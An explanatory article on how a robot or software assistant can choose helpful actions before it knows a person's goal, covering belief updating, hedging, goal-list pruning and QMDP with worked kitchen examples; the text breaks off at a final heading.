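# Choosing helpful actions when a person's goal is uncertain

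## Helping someone whose goal is not known

In artificial intelligence and robotics, assistance under goal uncertainty is the problem of how a machine should help a person before it knows what the person wants. A robot arm that feeds someone has to start moving while the person might want any of several bites on the plate. A file dialog can offer shortcuts to a few folders before the user has shown where the file should go. If either system waits until the goal is obvious, the person has often already done most of the work that help would have saved.

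The assistant is a machine, either a robot or software, that helps a person. A *goal* is whatever the person wants to bring about, and it determines how good each of the assistant's actions is. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, treat a goal as the set of world states that satisfy it, with a payoff of 1 in those states and 0 in all others. In their running example, a shopping agent helps a customer who has a particular set of items in mind for the cart. Payoffs can also vary by degree, such as the number of minutes saved.

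The assistant never observes the person's goal, only what the person does or writes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the simplest version of this situation. In each round, the person, who knows the goal, acts. The assistant sees that action and responds with one of its own, and then both receive the same reward, which depends on the two actions and the goal. Because they share the reward, they have no conflict of interest, and the difficulty is that the assistant doesn't know the goal. The person's action contributes directly to the reward and also gives the assistant evidence about the goal.

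The assistant uses that evidence to update its *belief*, the probabilities it assigns to the candidate goals. After each action, it multiplies each goal's probability by the chance that someone with that goal would have taken that action, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose tea is twice as probable as soup, and people making tea take down a mug twice as often as people making soup. Once the person takes down a mug, tea is four times as probable as soup. This update requires a model of how people with each goal behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states formally that the change in belief depends on both the observed action and the person's whole way of acting, including what they would have done with other goals. If people usually drank soup from mugs, taking down a mug would be much weaker evidence for tea.

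### Four goals in a kitchen

Suppose someone walks into a kitchen, and a household robot has time for one action before it learns anything more. The robot believes the person wants tea (with probability 0.4), coffee (0.3), soup (0.2) or a cold salad (0.1). The payoffs are the minutes saved for the person. A negative payoff means the robot has delayed them, for instance because they have to move a tea set out of the way.

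| Assistant's action | Tea (0.4) | Coffee (0.3) | Soup (0.2) | Cold salad (0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the tea set | 10 | -2 | -2 | -2 | 2.8 |
| Boil water | 5 | 5 | 5 | -1 | 4.4 |
| Clear the counter | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The last column weights each payoff by the probability of its goal. For the tea set that gives 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 minutes, and for boiling water 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 4.4 minutes.

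An assistant that acts on the most likely goal fetches the tea set, which saves more time than any other action if the person wants tea. But the probability of tea is only 0.4, so this guess is more likely to be wrong than right, and a wrong guess wastes two minutes. An assistant that follows the *expected-value rule* averages over all four goals and boils water instead. Boiling water saves five minutes less than fetching the tea set if the person wants tea, but the time it saves for coffee and soup more than makes up for this on average. The assistant also doesn't need to determine whether the person wants tea or coffee, because boiling water saves five minutes either way.

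Choosing with several candidate goals in view like this is called *hedging*, and how well it works depends on the goals' probabilities. If the probability of tea rises while the other three goals keep their proportions to one another, the average for fetching the tea set rises much faster than the average for boiling water, and the two are equal when the probability of tea is about 0.55. Above that point, the expected-value rule too favors fetching the tea set.

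### Predicting first, then acting

In shared autonomy, a person and an automatic system control a robot together. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) uses the robotics term "predict-then-act" for methods that first predict the person's goal with high probability and then assist with that goal alone. An earlier paper, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), calls the same two-stage scheme "predict-then-blend".

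A method of this kind can avoid acting on a weak guess by setting a confidence threshold and doing nothing until some goal passes it. In the kitchen, that would mean waiting, for an average of zero. Javdani and colleagues measured the effect of such caution in a feeding task, where people steered a fork on a robot arm towards one of several bites of food. On average, the predict-then-act method assisted for only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds to first reach its confidence threshold. Their alternative method turned the fork the right way and moved it towards all the bites at once. Participants commented that this early help was the most useful part, because orienting the fork and getting it close took the most time. However, a cluttered plate is a hard case for prediction, and Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that predict-then-act has been effective in simple scenes with few goals.

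Software assistants have a related problem when they skip the threshold. Ma and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, describe agents built on large language models as making confident assumptions early in a conversation about what a user wants, then failing to recover from them. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, partly blame the usual training method, in which human raters score a model's replies. Because each reply has to score well on its own, the model has little reason to ask a clarifying question or to hedge.

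### Useful for several goals, and perhaps best for none

A *robust action* is one that, under several of the candidate goals, leaves the person better off than waiting would. It can still do harm under the others. Boiling water is robust because it helps with tea, coffee and soup, but it wastes a minute if the person wants salad. The number of goals an action helps with is not a good measure of its value. Clearing the counter helps with all four, but only a little with each, so its average value is less than half that of boiling water.

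In the kitchen, boiling water is the best available action for both coffee and soup, but a robust action need not be the best one for any candidate goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. To add odds to the example, suppose the person is equally likely to care only about paperclips or only about staples. Making 90 of one item is then worth 90 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 45, while the mixed batch is worth 50 under either goal. A robot that knew the goal would make 90 of the item the person wanted, but for a robot that does not know, the mixed batch is the best choice until one goal becomes more probable than 5/9.

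A predict-then-act assistant never chooses the mixed batch, because it picks the best action for whichever goal it predicts, and the mixed batch is not the best action for any single goal. This is a more serious problem than an occasional wrong guess, because better prediction doesn't solve it unless the predictions become so accurate that hedging is unnecessary.

Whether any robust action exists depends on the assistant's situation, and this can change within seconds. Javdani and colleagues give the example of a robot hand and two objects. If the hand is directly between the objects, every movement towards one is a movement away from the other, so no action helps with both goals. If the hand starts further back, moving forward brings it closer to both, so the system can make progress even when the two goals are equally probable. Laidlaw and colleagues studied an assistant that helps a player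 build a house in the building game Minecraft without having seen the plan. The assistant can dig the foundation while knowing very little about which house the player has in mind, but it needs specific knowledge to add the final decorations.

### Measuring what ignorance costs

*Regret* is how much worse a choice is than the best choice for the true goal. If the person in the kitchen wants tea, boiling water has a regret of 5 minutes, because it saves five minutes and the tea set would have saved ten. Its regret is 0 for coffee and soup, and 3 for the salad, where it loses one minute and clearing the counter would have saved two. Its average regret, weighted by the probability of each goal, is 2.3 minutes, compared with 3.9 for the tea set. Average regret and average payoff always rank the actions the same way, because regret compares every action with the same benchmark, an assistant that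 knows the goal.

Regret can be measured against other benchmarks, so a regret figure means little unless the reader knows which one was used. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use "assistance regret", which compares what the pair earned over many rounds with what the best pair of policies (rules for what to do in each situation) would have earned, judged in hindsight. In their benchmark, the assistant still sees only the person's action. Assistance regret therefore includes losses from the pair's failure to work out a good way of signalling and responding, but not losses from the assistant lacking information that no signal could have carried.

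### When help takes many steps

The kitchen table covers a single action. Most help takes several, and what the person does between them gives the assistant new evidence. The standard model for such cases is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has a set of possible world states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, observations that give partial evidence about the current state, and a reward. Solving a POMDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. Ma and colleagues recall the classic result that an optimal policy needs no record of the past beyond the current belief about the hidden part of the state.

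*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, a 2007 conference paper by Alan Fern, Sriraam Natarajan, Kshitij Judah and Prasad Tadepalli of Oregon State University, applied this model to assistance. The much longer journal version, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), calls the result a hidden-goal Markov decision process. The assistant can observe the full state of the world, and only the person's goal is hidden. At the start of an episode, the person picks a goal from a finite set and keeps it. The person and the assistant then take turns acting, and the assistant can always choose to do nothing. The person need not act optimally, but the assistant needs an estimate of how they act. Each possible goal defines an ordinary planning problem, and the assistant cannot observe which of these problems it is in. Ordinary planning would be enough if it knew the goal, but without that knowledge,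 exact solutions are impractical for all but small cases.

Fern and colleagues tested the model on twelve graduate students in two simple computer games. In one, the student crossed a grid of 49 cells to fetch something, and the assistant tried to open the right door at each step. The assistant cut the students' actions by a little over half. Opening doors at random would have cut them by about 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have cut them by 78%. In the other game, the students cooked one of eight recipes, and the assistant cut their actions by 54% or 64%, depending on how it estimated the value of its own actions. These results are good, but the group was small and rather uniform, and it suited the model that the students were assigned their goals. Fern and colleagues did this because people in earlier informal trials had changed goals halfway, as they explained in a 2006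 version of the work.

Two of the four authors then separated the ways of helping more explicitly. In the introduction to their paper, Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, name three strategies open to an assistant that is uncertain about the goal:

- take actions that reveal the goal, for example by asking the person a question
- take actions that help achieve the most likely goals
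- take actions that help with a large number of possible goals

In the kitchen example, the three strategies would be asking what the person is making, fetching the tea set, and boiling water. Fern and Tadepalli leave out questions, reasoning that people and computers often lack a common language. That reason is much weaker now that the shopping agent of Ma and colleagues asks its questions in plain English. The strategies also overlap, since an assistant that keeps the two or three most likely goals and looks for an action that suits them all is following two of the strategies at once. The POMDP has no separate rule for any of the three. The assistant takes whichever action contributes most to expected total reward, whether that is a question, a bet on the most likely goals, or a robust action.

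### The person as a partner

Fern and colleagues model the person as part of the environment, with a fixed way of behaving whatever the assistant does. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modeled value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people actually want, as a game between two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on. The robot is not meant to adopt the human's desires as its own. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should aim to get that person coffee, not to have coffee itself.

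Treating the person as a player matters because people can teach. Someone who knows that the robot is watching may do a task less efficiently to make its purpose clearer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if no robot were there is in general not optimal for the human. They also prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about the reward, so belief is central to this model too. Researchers now use the name *assistance game* for models like this, in which the person and the assistant share a payoff and only the person knows what it depends on. Laidlaw and colleagues trace these models back to both Fern's group and the 2016 paper. They also cite a 2020 result by Rohin Shah and co-authors that, once the person's behaviour is fixed, finding the assistant's best response again means solving a POMDP.

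For years, these games had around ten possible goals or fewer. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, the goal is one of more than 10^400 possible houses. In their simulations, a model of a human builder working alone placed or broke about 200 blocks and got 71% of the house right. With the trained assistant's help, the model placed or broke about 158 blocks, and the pair got 80% of the house right.

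The designers fixed even a set of that size in advance, as they did the four goals in the kitchen. Ma and colleagues object that people who talk to an assistant do not pick from such a set. In their example, a customer starts out wanting to buy cake ingredients, decides on a vanilla cake for twelve, and adds that it must contain no dairy after the agent asks a question. No designer could have listed every such request in advance, so the agent has to build its list of candidate goals during the conversation and keep revising it.

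## Making and cutting the list of candidate goals

If an assistant never lists a goal as a candidate, or cuts it from the list, that goal has no influence on which action the assistant rates best.

### Ranking goals by what the person does

The usual way of ranking goals from someone's actions assumes that people are fairly efficient. An action counts in favor of the goals it leads towards and against the goals for which it would be a detour. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, use a standard formula for the probability that a person with goal g takes action a:

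P(a | g) = exp(−β × C(a, g)) / Σ exp(−β × C(b, g))

Here C(a, g) is the estimated length of the shortest route to the goal that starts with action a, and the sum covers every action b the person could take instead. β sets how efficient the person is assumed to be. If β is zero, all actions are equally probable whatever the goal, so the assistant learns nothing from watching the person. If β is large, a single detour almost rules out a goal.

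Suppose the person in the kitchen can open either the cupboard or the fridge first, and opens the fridge. Starting at the fridge takes two more steps than starting at the cupboard if the goal is tea or coffee, two fewer if it is salad, and the same number if it is soup. With β = 1, the probability of opening the fridge first is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, for tea or coffee, 0.50 for soup and 0.88 for salad.

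| Goal | Belief before | Probability of opening the fridge | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.048 | 0.18 |
| Coffee | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.036 | 0.13 |
| Soup | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.37 |
| Cold salad | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.088 | 0.32 |

The products add up to 0.272, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. This one action moves the two least likely goals to the top of the list.

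An assistant that had already cut its list to tea and coffee would have learned nothing from the same action, because opening the fridge is equally unlikely for both. It would still favor tea over coffee by four to three. The update only multiplies probabilities, so it can never restore a goal the assistant has cut. The only warning sign would be that neither remaining goal explained the action well. An assistant that cuts its list therefore also needs a way to add goals.

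### Finding candidates

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wanted to explain how people come up with candidate goals when there are too many possibilities to consider them all. Their 100 participants watched animations of an agent stacking lettered blocks and guessed which English word it was spelling. The blocks in each round could spell between 145 and 807 words.

Their model of these guesses first proposes words by completing whatever part of a word the tower already spells. If the tower reads "ink", it may propose "pink". It then uses the efficiency formula to weight each new word by how well it fits all the actions so far, and adjusts the weight so that words the first step proposes more readily get no advantage. If the agent adds a P and then puts a T on top of it, "pink" loses most of its weight, because someone spelling it would have to take the T off again. Finally, the model draws a fixed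 number of candidates according to their weights and merges identical ones. It repeats this procedure after every action, so a word that dropped out can return.

Lengthening the list helped only slightly. The model gave the true word an average probability of 0.15 with two candidates and 0.18 with either ten or fifty. Checking the proposals against the actions mattered more. When a crude method proposed fifty candidates by completing any tower on the table, the true word's average probability was 0.07 without the check and 0.16 with it. Exact inference over every possible word was about as accurate as the full model, but it had to track hundreds of words.

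### From a conversation to a ranked list

A conversation has no equivalent of the dictionary that supplies the possible goals in a block game. Ma and colleagues call this harder case an *open-universe assistance game*. The person has several goals at once, which don't come from a known set and can change, multiply or disappear during the conversation. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied. For the customer buying cake ingredients, the flavor, the size and the lack of dairy would each be a separate goal.

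Ma and colleagues consider exact inference in such a game intractable. Their approximate method is GOOD, short for "GOals from Open-ended Dialogue", and they make no claim that it is optimal. As their May 2026 revision describes it, GOOD does the following as the conversation proceeds:

1. A language model reads the conversation and the current list, then writes several new goal sets. Each set contains up to eight wants, which can be vague or specific and can include things the person has only hinted at.
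2. The language model picks out sets that are irrelevant, unsafe or very repetitive, and GOOD removes them. It also removes any set whose loss score in the comparisons reaches five.
3. GOOD draws 30% of all possible pairs of sets. For each pair, the language model judges which set better represents what the person wants. It can also call the two equally likely or equally unlikely.
4. The winner of a comparison gets two win points and the loser two loss points. Two equally likely sets get one win point each, and two equally unlikely sets get one loss point each.
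5. GOOD turns each set's points into an estimated win rate and sorts the sets into a certain group and an uncertain group. The action planner, also a language model, receives both groups. Its instructions are to act only for the certain sets and to ask the person about the others.

A placeholder for "some other goal" always stays on the list.

The win rate in the last step comes from a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. For a set with w win points and l loss points, the distribution's mean is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2), and its variance shrinks with more comparisons. By default, a set counts as certain if the mean is at least 0.85 and the variance is at most 0.02. Two wins without a loss give a mean of 5/6, or 0.83, which is too low, and a third win raises it to 0.88. A set with one loss needs eight wins to reach 0.85.

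At these settings the variance threshold never makes a difference, because any set with a mean of 0.85 or more has been through enough comparisons to bring its variance below 0.016. A lower threshold would make a difference, and in the appendix, scores rose as Ma and colleagues lowered it. Setting the mean threshold too low or too high gave worse scores. However, they ran this test on a single simulated shopper, a busy marketing manager with a nut allergy who wanted to bake a cake, and used the chosen values for household robots and programming too. They note that users may want different thresholds depending on how much risk they accept.

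The mean also isn't the probability that the person has those goals. The means of different sets don't add up to one, and a set can score 0.9 because it was compared with weak alternatives. The means therefore can't replace the probabilities in the expected-value rule. GOOD lets the language model that plans its actions weigh the goals.

An earlier version of the method stayed closer to Bayes' rule. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, had a language model role-play someone with each candidate goal and measured how probable the person's actual words were in that role. One extra candidate was someone with no stated goal. If the words were most probable in that role, the list was probably missing a goal, and the system proposed new ones. It then used the simplest form of top-k, passing the k most likely goals to the planner so that the planner could choose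 actions useful for several of them. Human raters saw no significant improvement over a version that tracked no goals.

### Does better ranking lead to better help?

To test the ranking step alone, Ma and colleagues used 30 multiple-choice questions, with answers in place of goals. Each question had five possible answers, each worded four ways, making 20 candidates. A method was correct if its top candidate was any wording of the right answer. Pairwise comparison was correct 100% of the time. Asking a language model directly for the most likely candidate, or for probabilities over all 20, was correct 56% to 63% of the time. Pairwise comparison's advantage may come partly from extra computation, since comparing even 30% of the pairs takes 57 calls to the model.

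In the second version of the test, a language model wrote ten candidate answers itself, so the right one might not be among them. All the methods scored between 27% and 37%. Pairwise comparison got 33%, slightly less than a model that answered the question directly. Better ranking therefore helped a great deal when the right answer was on the list, but didn't help when the model wrote the list itself. These questions are an imperfect stand-in for a person's goals, though, because they test facts the model may not know, while a shopper can correct a wrong guess in the next message.

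Ma and colleagues then tested the whole method on shopping, household tasks in a simulator, writing code and fixing software bugs. They compared two versions of GOOD, one that uses pairwise comparisons and one that prompts for the most likely set, against agents that used the conversation or a summary of it but kept no list of goals. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat these agents on task performance, at a somewhat higher cost per round. But they tried seven configurations of GOOD and only one of each other agent, which gave GOOD more chances to get a high score.

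Language models also played the people in these tests and graded the results. To check the grading, Ma and colleagues asked human raters to score some of the shopping carts and robot actions from a smaller set of runs. The table gives the average scores in percent.

| Method | Shopping, human raters | Shopping, language model | Robot, human raters | Robot, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, no goal list | 65 | 76 | 44 | 29 |
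| GOOD with pairwise comparison | 75 | 82 | 63 | 76 |
| GOOD with direct prompting | 77 | 84 | 62 | 48 |

The human raters also preferred both versions of GOOD, which is better evidence for goal lists than the automatic scores alone. Ma and colleagues report correlations of 0.99 and 0.85 between human and automatic scores, but the three averages in each domain reproduce those figures, so each correlation rests on three points. In the robot tasks, the language model's scores for the two versions of GOOD differed by 28 points, while the human raters' scores differed by less than two. The human raters also did not clearly prefer pairwise comparison to direct prompting in either domain, although pairwise comparison did much better on the multiple-choice questions.

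### Proposing goals for a robot arm

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes goals in a similar way for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The system uses a particle filter, which tracks something hidden by keeping a set of weighted guesses. Each guess is an action and an object, such as opening the oven.

A language model receives a description of the scene and the history of earlier goals, and makes many independent proposals for the current goal. The robot groups proposals that mean the same thing. It estimates how much of the range of likely proposals it has already seen, using the formula 1 − (goals proposed only once)/(all proposals), and stops collecting proposals when the estimate reaches 0.95. Suppose that out of 20 proposals, nine are to pick up the sponge, six to open the oven, four to pour coffee and one to throw the mustard. The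 estimate is then 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. The robot drops the mustard goal and gives the other goals starting weights of 9/19, 6/19 and 4/19.

The length of the list therefore depends on how varied the proposals are. However, the 0.95 describes only the language model's proposals, so the estimate can reach 0.95 even if the model never proposes the person's actual goal.

As the person moves the joystick, the robot raises the weight of goals for which it would have moved in a similar direction. If the joystick points away from the robot's motion for every goal on the list, the robot stops helping, and the language model uses this information when it next proposes goals. Otherwise, the robot helps only when one goal's weight exceeds 0.8, and it then contributes 10% of the motion. The robot tracks several goals but doesn't hedge between them, so it is a predict-then-act system whose list of goals keeps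 changing.

In a study with 12 participants, 11 preferred this system to the alternatives, including steering the arm without help. Tasks took about as long as they did without help, but the participants spent less of that time using the joystick. Fu and colleagues found that the system identified the goal more accurately than CASPER, which also proposes goals with a large pretrained model but commits to a single guess. The two systems differ in more than their lists, so the comparison doesn't show that the list alone caused the improvement.

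### What a shorter list can cost

Once the assistant has a list of goals with probabilities, it may keep only the k most probable and choose the action with the highest average payoff across them, weighted by probability. Let e be the total probability of the dropped goals, and W the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs across all actions and goals. The chosen action's average payoff over the full list is then at most e × W below that of the best action.

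To see why, compare the action the assistant chose with the action that is best for the full list. The chosen action is at least as good on average over the goals the assistant kept, because the assistant picked the best action for those goals. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one doesn't change which action is best. Any advantage of the other action must therefore come from the dropped goals. That advantage is at most W under each dropped goal, and the dropped goals have a total probability of e, so the overall advantage can't exceed e × W.

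In the kitchen, payoffs range from −2 to 10, so W is 12. With k = 1, the assistant keeps only tea and fetches the tea set, which saves an average of 2.8 minutes instead of 4.4. It loses 1.6 minutes, while the bound is 0.6 × 12 = 7.2. With k = 2, it keeps tea and coffee. Boiling water then saves an average of 5 minutes and fetching the tea set saves 4.9, so the assistant boils water and loses nothing. The bound is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6.

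The bound for k = 1 is too loose to be useful here, since even waiting, the worst action, loses only 4.4 minutes. A tighter version replaces W with the range of payoffs under each dropped goal, multiplies each range by that goal's probability and adds the results. This gives 3.9 for k = 1 and 1.8 for k = 2. Both versions cover only goals that were on the full list with the right probabilities, so neither protects against a goal that nobody proposed.

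### Rare goals with severe consequences

A small e can still be dangerous if W is large. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that the person has come to repair the kettle. In that case, switching it on would delay them by 300 minutes, fetching the tea set would again delay them by two, and clearing the counter would save them two. The probabilities of the other four goals keep their proportions, so each is multiplied by 0.98.

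| Assistant's action | Average over the top four goals | Payoff if the person is repairing the kettle | Average over all five goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the tea set | 2.80 | -2 | 2.70 |
| Boil water | 4.40 | -300 | -1.69 |
| Clear the counter | 2.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Wait | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

A top-4 assistant drops the repair from its list and boils water, which is now the worst of the four actions. It loses 4.39 minutes on average compared with fetching the tea set. The dropped probability is only 0.02, but W has risen to 310, so the bound is 6.2 minutes. Fetching the tea set is already better once the damage from boiling exceeds about 80 minutes.

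Based on the tighter bound, the assistant could instead rank goals by probability times the range of payoffs. The repair then scores 0.02 × 302, or about 6.0, and tea scores 0.392 × 10, or about 3.9, so the repair goes to the top of the list. But the assistant would have to estimate a goal's payoffs before deciding whether to keep it, which is some of the work a shorter list is supposed to save.

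Lists from language models can have this problem too. Fu and colleagues' robot arm drops goals that the language model proposes only once, and these can easily include a rare but important goal. GOOD instructs the language model to remove unsafe goal sets, but this doesn't stop it from leaving out a safe goal such as the kettle repair. That omission is dangerous because the kettle repair is the only goal under which boiling water does serious harm. A shopping agent would face the same danger if its list left out an allergy that the customer hasn't mentioned yet.

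### The same goal several times

Language models tend to express one idea in several ways, so a list of three candidates may contain only one distinct goal. Suppose the ranking scores each wording separately and gives them all tea's high score, so the top three goals are making tea, brewing a pot of tea and having a cup of tea. Every action has the same payoff under all three, so the assistant fetches the tea set and loses 1.6 minutes, just as it would with k = 1.

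If the wordings split tea's probability instead, tea can drop out of the top three even though it is the most likely goal. With five wordings at 0.08 each, for example, every one ranks below the salad at 0.10.

Merging duplicates and adding up their probabilities solves both problems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do this when the wording is identical, and Fu and colleagues group proposals that have the same action and object. GOOD scores each set separately, so its list may fill with copies. Its removal prompt covers very repetitive sets but doesn't allow merging, and its proposal prompt encourages sets with different levels of detail, which makes overlap likely.

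Two candidate goals are duplicates if every action available to the assistant has the same payoff under both. Making black tea and making green tea are the same goal for a robot deciding whether to boil water, but different goals for a robot deciding which tin to open.

### A fixed number or a cut-off

A fixed k makes the amount of computation predictable, but the dropped probability can vary widely. With k = 2, the kitchen assistant drops 0.3 of the probability. If ten goals were equally likely, it would drop 0.8. A probability cut-off, which drops every goal below a certain level, adapts to the belief but can fail when many goals are each improbable. If 20 goals had a probability of 0.05 each, a cut-off at 0.06 would drop them all. A third rule drops the least likely goals as long as their total probability stays below a limit. This controls e directly, but the list may become very long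 when the assistant knows little.

Barenboim, Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2023), in *Data Association Aware POMDP Planning with Hypothesis Pruning Performance Guarantees*, compared rules of all three kinds in robot navigation. Their candidates were explanations of which landmark the robot had seen, rather than goals. Like helping a person whose goal is uncertain, this problem is a POMDP in which considering every possibility would take too much computation.

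When the planner drops candidates at every step, the errors accumulate. Barenboim and colleagues show that if it drops at most a probability Δ at each of T steps, the estimated value of any given policy is off by at most Δ × (T² + 3T)/2 times the largest reward for a single step. With Δ = 0.01, that is 0.65 times the largest reward over ten steps and 2.3 times over twenty. Their planner uses this formula to work out how much probability it can drop at each step, given how much loss the user says is acceptable.

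In their simulation, a robot had to reach three waypoints in order, and every method had the same limit on planning time. The planner with a loss limit reached the third waypoint in nine of ten trials. The best fixed number of candidates (k = 1, ahead of 3 and 10) and the best cut-off each succeeded in six. A planner that kept every candidate succeeded in only two, because it had too little time to explore its possible actions. With ten trials per method, the difference between nine and six could easily be chance, but the full list's poor result is harder to attribute to chance. The e × W bound counts only the loss from ignoring goals, and when planning time is short, considering too many goals can cause a larger loss.

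## Choosing the action with the best average result

In the kitchen example, the assistant acted only once, so one average per action was enough. When help takes many steps, the value of an action also depends on what the assistant does next, which depends on what it has learned by then. For example, boiling water helps little if the assistant then gets out the wrong cups.

The expected-value rule still applies, as long as each action's payoff includes the results of the steps that follow. Robotics researchers usually work with costs, such as the time or distance left to the goal, so the best action is the one with the lowest average cost.

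### Why exact planning is impractical

An exact solution to a POMDP specifies what the assistant should do after every possible sequence of events. If the assistant and the person each have four possible actions per step, there are 16 possible combinations in one step and more than a trillion possible sequences over ten steps. Each sequence can leave the assistant with a different belief, which may call for a different action. The assistant can't postpone planning its later actions, because the value of its first action depends on them.

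The problem is even harder for a robot arm, because its positions and movements form a continuous range instead of a short list. Javdani and colleagues therefore use an approximation called QMDP, or hindsight optimization, which they trace to a 1995 paper by Michael Littman, Anthony Cassandra and Leslie Kaelbling.

### Planning as if the goal will soon be known

With a known goal, the assistant faces an ordinary planning problem, called a Markov decision process or MDP. Q is the usual symbol for the value of an action in such a problem, which explains the name QMDP. The method has four steps:

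1. For each candidate goal g, work out the cost of taking action a now and then helping with g as well as possible until the end. This is the action value Q(g, a).
2. Average the action values over the goals, weighted by the belief b: Q(b, a) = Σ b(g) × Q(g, a).
3. Take the action with the lowest average.
4. Observe what the person does, update the belief, and start again.

In the first step, each goal has its own plan for what follows the action. After the assistant boils water, the plan for tea moves on to the teapot and the plan for soup moves on to the bowls. Only the current action has to be the same for all goals. The average is therefore the result to expect if the assistant acts once without knowing the goal and then learns it.

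Two formulas show what this changes. Let V(π, g) be the total cost of following policy π when the goal is g. The exact cost and the QMDP estimate are:

Exact: V*(b) = min over π of [Σ b(g) × V(π, g)]

QMDP: V′(b) = Σ b(g) × [min over π of V(π, g)]

The exact version averages over the goals before minimizing, so a single policy has to serve all the goals until the person's actions distinguish between them. QMDP minimizes for each goal before averaging, so it can use a different policy for each one.

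Swapping the order can lower the result but never raise it. For any goal, the policy designed for that goal has a cost no higher than any other policy's. This remains true after averaging over the goals, so V′(b) can't exceed V*(b). QMDP's estimate is therefore a lower bound on the real cost, so it is either exactly right or too optimistic.

The optimism does no harm if it affects all actions equally, but it matters when it makes a poor action look best. Suppose the person is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and the tins are in the next room. Fetching the right tin takes 2 minutes, fetching the wrong one takes 6 because the robot has to go back, and fetching both takes 3. The robot can also ask which drink the person wants, which takes half a minute and gives it the answer, or wait for a tenth of a minute. The person is reading a newspaper and does nothing that would reveal the goal.

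| First action | QMDP's estimate (minutes) | Actual average cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch one tin | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Fetch both tins | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Ask, then fetch the right tin | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wait | 2.1 | 2.6 |

QMDP estimates that waiting will lead to a total of 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 minutes, because it assumes that the robot will know the right tin one step later. But the robot learns nothing by waiting, so the best it can do afterwards is ask, which brings the total to 2.6 minutes. QMDP chooses to wait, and since nothing has changed at the next step, it keeps waiting for as long as the person keeps reading.

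This is why QMDP never seeks information. Asking a question takes time and only provides knowledge that QMDP assumes it will get anyway. The same optimism can also make it pass over a robust action. If the robot had no way of asking, fetching both tins would be the best choice, but QMDP would still wait, because it accounts for uncertainty about the goal only when choosing its next action and assumes the uncertainty will be gone after that.

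If the person were walking towards the tins, it would be sensible to wait, because a short wait might well reveal the goal. Javdani and colleagues rely on this kind of situation. Someone steering a robot arm is moving the joystick most of the time, so evidence about the goal keeps arriving without the robot having to seek it. They cite earlier work in which QMDP did about as well, under similar conditions, as methods that plan to gather information. They also think it is partly an advantage that QMDP doesn't seek information. An arm that did so would have to move to a place where different goals require clearly different joystick movements, whether or not the person wanted to go there.

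### Two equally likely goals

The positions of the possible goals affect how much QMDP can help before the person's goal is known. Suppose a robot hand is at (0, 0) and can move one unit. The person has one of two goals, each with probability 0.5, and the cost is the distance left to that goal. In the first layout, the goals are ahead of the hand, at (−1, 10) and (1, 10). In the second, they are on either side of it, at (−5, 0) and (5, 0).

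| Goals | Move | Distance gained on left goal | Distance gained on right goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Straight ahead | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Ahead | Towards the right goal | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Either side | Towards the right goal | -1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Either side | Straight ahead | -0.099 | -0.099 | -0.099 |

When the goals are ahead, each is √101, or about 10.05 units, away. Moving one unit straight ahead reduces both distances to √82, or about 9.06. This move has the best average result, though it is not the best move for either goal, and the person does almost as well as they would with a robot that knew the goal.

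When the goals are on either side, no direction helps on average, because the distances to the two goals add up to ten everywhere on the line between them and to more than ten everywhere else. The robot therefore has nothing useful to do until its belief about the goal changes.

The assistant has the same belief in both layouts, and it is as uncertain as it can be between two goals. A robust action therefore doesn't require confidence in any one goal, but it does require a step that serves several of them.

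When there is no overlap, more confidence does increase the average gain. If the probability of the right goal rises to 0.6, moving one unit towards it gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units on average, which is the difference between the two probabilities. Javdani and colleagues' arm follows the slope of the average cost, so in this layout its push towards the likelier goal grows in proportion to that difference. It then behaves much like a predict-then-act system that helps more as its confidence grows. When the goals are ahead, moving straight forward gains 0.994 units whatever the probabilities are.

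The robot can also run out of actions that help with both goals. From (0, 9), another step forward brings the hand only 0.41 units closer to each goal, and at (0, 10) the hand is directly between them. By then the person has to have shown which one they want, but the robot has already covered most of the distance.

### Making it fast enough for a robot arm

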